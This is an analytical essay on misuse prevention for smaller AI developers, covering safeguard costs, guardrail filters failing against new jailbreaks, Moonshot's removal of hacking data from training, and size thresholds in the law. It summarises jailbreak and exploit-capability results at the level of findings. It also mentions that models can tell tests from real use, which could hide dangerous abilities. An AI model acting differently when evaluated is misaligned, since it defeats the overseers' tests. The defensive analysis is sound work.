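Smaller developers can get many tools for preventing misuse for free, but there is little evidence of how well the tools work when a small firm runs them. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that some safeguards are becoming more popular, but that more research is needed on how robust they are in practice for different users, including small and medium-sized firms. Better data on how people use deployed models would help. For now, the evidence is mostly indirect and comes from costs, surveys and laboratory tests of individual tools.

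### Why prevention costs small firms more

Red-teaming, monitoring and incident response cost a developer about the same whether it handles many requests or few. Suppose a prevention programme costs $5 million a year (the numbers here are invented). A provider with a billion requests a year pays half a cent per request, while one with 10 million pays 50 cents. If the smaller firm charges 10 cents per request, its whole revenue is $1 million, so it would have to raise its price at least fivefold to pay for the same programme, which its customers wouldn't accept.

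An attacker who jailbreaks a model gets the same help whether its developer has a thousand other customers or a hundred million, so the potential harm doesn't shrink with the developer's customer base.

Shared tools remove only some of these costs. The table divides the $5 million into four parts, on the assumption that the firm uses a free filter and public test methods.

| Yearly cost | Developer does everything | Developer uses shared tools |
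|---|---|---|
| Building and updating a filter | $2.0 million | $0 |
| Fitting the filter to the product | $0.3 million | $0.3 million |
| Red-teaming | $1.2 million | $0.4 million |
| Staff to review alerts and respond | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Total | $5.0 million | $2.2 million |
| Per request, at 10 million requests | 50 cents | 22 cents |

Sharing prevention work cuts the small firm's bill by more than half in this example, but the firm still pays more than twice what it charges, mostly for staff.

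Some staff costs are lower for developers with less traffic. If a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests, a firm with 10 million requests a year has about 5,000 false alarms. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes about 420 hours, or a quarter of one person's working year. A provider with a billion requests a year would need about 23 people for the same job, so the cost per request is the same for both.

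Keeping someone on duty at all hours takes about five people, however few alerts arrive, because a year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works about 1,800 of them. At $100,000 each, they would cost the small firm nearly 5 cents per request. Most small firms would have no one on duty at night, and the attackers who used one stolen token to take over a victim's cloud systems needed only about three hours. Several firms could share one team, as many already do for ordinary network security. Twenty firms splitting the cost would pay about $25,000 each.

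Fitting a filter to a product is also harder for a small firm because it sees few attacks. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, a firm with 10 million requests a year gets about 100 harmful ones. It may never find out about those its filter misses, so it has little evidence for setting a threshold. A provider with a billion requests a year gets about 10,000 harmful ones and can afford investigators to look for those its filter missed.

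### What surveys say about small firms

Small firms are adopting AI faster than they are setting up formal ways to check it, according to a survey by Pax8, a marketplace for AI and cloud products. *SMBs Are Building AI, But Lacking Governance* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 67% of the small and medium-sized businesses surveyed had built at least one AI tool now in regular use. Another 19% were working on prototypes, and 46% were building or testing AI agents.

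Only 36% had a formal review process for the AI they had built, while 41% said they reviewed it consistently but didn't document their reviews. It isn't clear which firms these percentages describe, because the article applies them to "the 81%" who use their own AI tools, but 81% is its figure for American firms and 67% is its overall figure.

The survey covered businesses already engaged with AI, so it is weak evidence about small firms in general. Pax8 also sells to this market and gains if firms believe everyone is building AI and needs help managing it.

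The bigger limitation is that the survey asked about reviewing AI, not about preventing misuse. A firm could formally review its chatbot for accuracy and cost without testing it against prompt injection, while a firm with no formal review might be fairly well protected because it uses a hosted model with strong safeguards. The results therefore don't show how many small firms run a filter, or how many attacks their safeguards stop.

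In the previous six months, 35% of the firms had discovered AI running in the business that nobody had approved. This finding does bear directly on misuse, because a firm can't attach a filter, even a free one, to a tool it doesn't know about.

### Open filters against unfamiliar attacks

A free filter is much less useful if it detects only attacks that resemble its training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten publicly available filters from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and Allen AI on 1,445 prompts covering 21 kinds of attack. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but it scored 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks and only 33.8% on new ones.

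The study suggests that the filters may have seen the public benchmark prompts in training. If so, a small firm that picks the filter with the best published score may get the one that memorised the most prompts. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B generalised best, with a gap of only 6.5 percentage points between its scores on public and new prompts.

The 33.8% accuracy on new prompts is a rough estimate. Given the overall accuracy of 85.3%, only about a tenth of the prompts, or roughly 145, can have been new. With a sample that small, the true figure could plausibly be from 26% to 42%. Even 42% would be less than half the filter's accuracy on familiar prompts.

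The drop would also make account monitoring less effective. Suppose, as a simplification, that a filter's accuracy equals the share of attacks it blocks. At 91%, it blocks about ten attempts for each one it misses, which gives the firm a record that could justify a ban. At 33.8%, it blocks only about one attempt for every two it misses, which gives the firm very little evidence of misuse.

One kind of jailbreak made two filters, Granite-Guardian and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B, write harmful content instead of blocking it. A product that uses only the filter's verdict wouldn't show that text to a customer, but it wouldn't get a usable verdict either. The software should therefore block the request whenever the filter doesn't return a clear verdict.

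Attackers may not need access to the filter they want to beat. In one experiment in *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025), prompts developed against an open-weight model got past open and hosted filters about 82% of the time on average.

Bengio and colleagues cite research in which chatbots were more likely to behave harmfully in languages that were rare in their training data. A small team that adapts an open-weight model to a minority language may therefore start with a model that is unusually weak at refusing harmful requests. A shared filter trained mostly on English may be weak in the same languages, so the model and the filter could both miss the same requests.

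A firm can cheaply check a filter on its own product by writing test prompts that aren't in any public collection. Testing 150 of them would show the filter's accuracy to within about eight percentage points, which is enough to tell a filter that works from one that has only memorised a benchmark.

Smaller developers can also choose a safer model, and public comparisons make that easier. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduced an index that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones. The index gives refusals more weight and includes a test of whether they hold up against common adversarial techniques.

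The index tests hosted models through their makers' own services, and open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. A firm using a hosted model can therefore take the score as a rough guide to what it will get. For a team adapting an open-weight model, the score is a starting point, because it doesn't reflect any filter the team adds or any safety training the team accidentally undoes. Tests for malicious tool calls are planned for a later version, so the index is not yet much help to a firm mainly worried about hijacked agents.

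### Whether size is what matters

FAR.AI's test in July 2026 suggests that prevention is not mainly a question of money. The two models with the weakest safeguards, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, came from very large companies, which could have used defences that their rivals already run.

The most likely explanation is that the companies differed in how much priority they gave to safeguards and how long they had worked on them. This is an inference, since the test measured safeguards and not budgets or management decisions. But differences within one company also support it. Grok 4.5 improved on its predecessor in biology but not in the other four domains, and a lack of money wouldn't explain that pattern.

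A published safety plan is a poor guide to how much priority a developer gives safety. Bengio and colleagues list safety frameworks, which set out how a developer will manage serious risks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Much smaller companies, including the coding start-up Magic, have also published them, so the cost of writing one is evidently not a great obstacle. The same report notes that outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks are still limited.

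FAR.AI's results show that money isn't enough to produce strong safeguards, but they don't show that a small company could do as well as Anthropic or OpenAI, because all four providers tested were large. Size may still matter for firms too small to have anyone who can work on safeguards.

Timm and colleagues found that an expert's jailbreaks and random combinations agreed closely on which domains were weakest for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten pairs of model and domain). A small developer that can't hire an expert red-teamer could therefore use cheap random testing to decide where to focus its limited time, although this evidence covers only two models.

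Running the random search on one product from each of 20 small developers would show whether small developers do worse than large ones or simply vary as much. The search cost about $5,000 in model calls for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so 20 searches would cost around $100,000 at the same rate.

### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is a safeguard that users can't simply remove from an open-weight model. Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory much smaller than Google but not a small firm, tried it with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026.

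The developer's previous model, Kimi K3, had shown that refusals were not enough. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined K3 that summer and published the results as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations.

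Moonshot found that K3.1 Pro became better at hacking as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the later reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

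To measure the effect, Moonshot gave the model the source code and a short hint for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, and asked it to build exploits that could run any code the attacker chose. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%. On the same test, K3 solved 33.3% and DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

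The cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points). If every task were equally hard and the three attempts independent, the success rate per attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%. An attacker would then need an average of 2.4 attempts per exploit instead of 1.8, which is little extra effort. With K3, the attacker would have needed about eight attempts.

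Attackers can also use DeepSeek's model, so the cuts matter only as far as they lower the best result available from any open model. On Moonshot's test, they lowered it from 90.5% to 85.7%. This is consistent with the company's stated aim, quoted in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The aim is modest because it allows each new open model to be as dangerous as the most dangerous one already available. That level can also still rise if other developers don't follow the same aim.

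Hacking is probably one of the hardest subjects to remove. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as fixing it, so a model that codes well will be able to do some hacking whatever its developer leaves out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering works better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. They cite research in which filtering was ten times as effective at preventing harmful retraining as defences added later. Biology may be easier to separate from a model's other skills, so Moonshot's result is weak evidence about how well filtering would work against weapons.

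Filtering training data suits small model developers better than most safeguards in one respect, because it costs nothing per request and needs no staff on duty. However, only a developer that trains its own model can use it fully. Checking a very large collection of text is also expensive, and mistakes remove useful material.

Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks as a precaution while vetted security partners evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A delay gives defenders a head start, but many organisations take much longer than two weeks to install fixes.

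### How the law treats size

Lawmakers have mostly placed fewer requirements on small developers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliated companies, must publish a safety framework, follow it and report on their assessments of catastrophic risk. Covered developers with lower revenue mainly have to publish basic information about new models and report serious safety incidents.

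New York's RAISE Act was signed in December 2025. The legislature had set the threshold for covered developers at $100 million spent on computing for training, but amendments agreed with the governor changed it to $500 million in annual revenue, as in California.

The EU's AI Act bases its requirements more on the model than on the size of the company. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and requires the provider, whatever its size, to test the model against attacks and reduce the risks. Under the Act, compliance should also take account of a provider's size, with simpler methods allowed for small and medium-sized firms.

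Most smaller developers fall outside the strictest rules in all three jurisdictions. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a team that adapts an open-weight model generally counts as the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few teams come close to that. A firm that builds a chatbot on a hosted model has no obligations under the rules for model providers, although other parts of the AI Act may apply to its product.

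Some small companies have nevertheless signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Bengio and colleagues list 27 signatories as of December 2025, including Lawise and the French start-up Pleias as well as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This shows that small firms are willing to take part, but it is weak evidence that they prevent misuse. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so most small signatories have in practice committed only to documentation and copyright rules.

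Bengio and colleagues thought it too early to judge how the new laws would affect risk. The American laws also rely mainly on disclosure, so a company with weak safeguards could comply fully as long as it describes them accurately.

### Exempting smaller developers

One argument for exempting smaller developers is that fixed compliance costs take up a larger share of their revenue. If complying with a law cost a hypothetical $1 million a year, a company earning $500 million would spend 0.2% of its revenue on compliance, while one earning $5 million would spend 20%. Such rules could keep new companies out of the market and leave customers with fewer suppliers.

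Large companies may also benefit from strict rules, whether or not they intend to. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, raises this conflict of interest in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. He thinks many of the leading laboratories' safety concerns are genuine, but points out that the laboratories lack strong protection against cheaper rivals. This is a good reason to look closely at who drafts a rule, though a rule that helps a large company can still reduce misuse.

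The case against exemptions is that attackers choose tools by how well they work and what they cost, not by the developer's revenue. If strict rules make large companies' models harder to misuse, attackers can move to an exempt model that is good enough for the job. This matters more as the gap between models narrows. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones, according to the same Tom's Hardware article. Revenue is also a poor measure of danger, since a company can give away a powerful model and earn little from it.

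A threshold based on computing power is closer to what matters, but it misses models that become capable through distillation, which may take far fewer than 10^26 operations.

Both sides of the argument are partly right because "smaller developer" covers very different companies. A shop that runs a chatbot on a hosted model gives an attacker almost nothing they couldn't get directly from the supplier. Its main risk is to its own customers' data, so rules on catastrophic misuse would cost it money for little benefit. A start-up that releases a model able to write exploits adds much more risk, even if it has only 30 employees.

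Exemptions would therefore make more sense if they depended on what a developer's models can do. A small company would have no obligations until its model scored above a set threshold on a test of dangerous capability, such as the exploit tests that the British and American institutes ran on Kimi K3. It would then have to show that its safeguards resist known jailbreaks or, if it releases the weights, that it has limited what the model can do. A government institute could run the capability tests and cover their fixed cost.

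This approach depends on reliable tests, which are getting harder to ensure. Bengio and colleagues warn that models can increasingly tell tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. A developer near the limit would also have a reason to test badly, which is another argument for having someone else do the testing.
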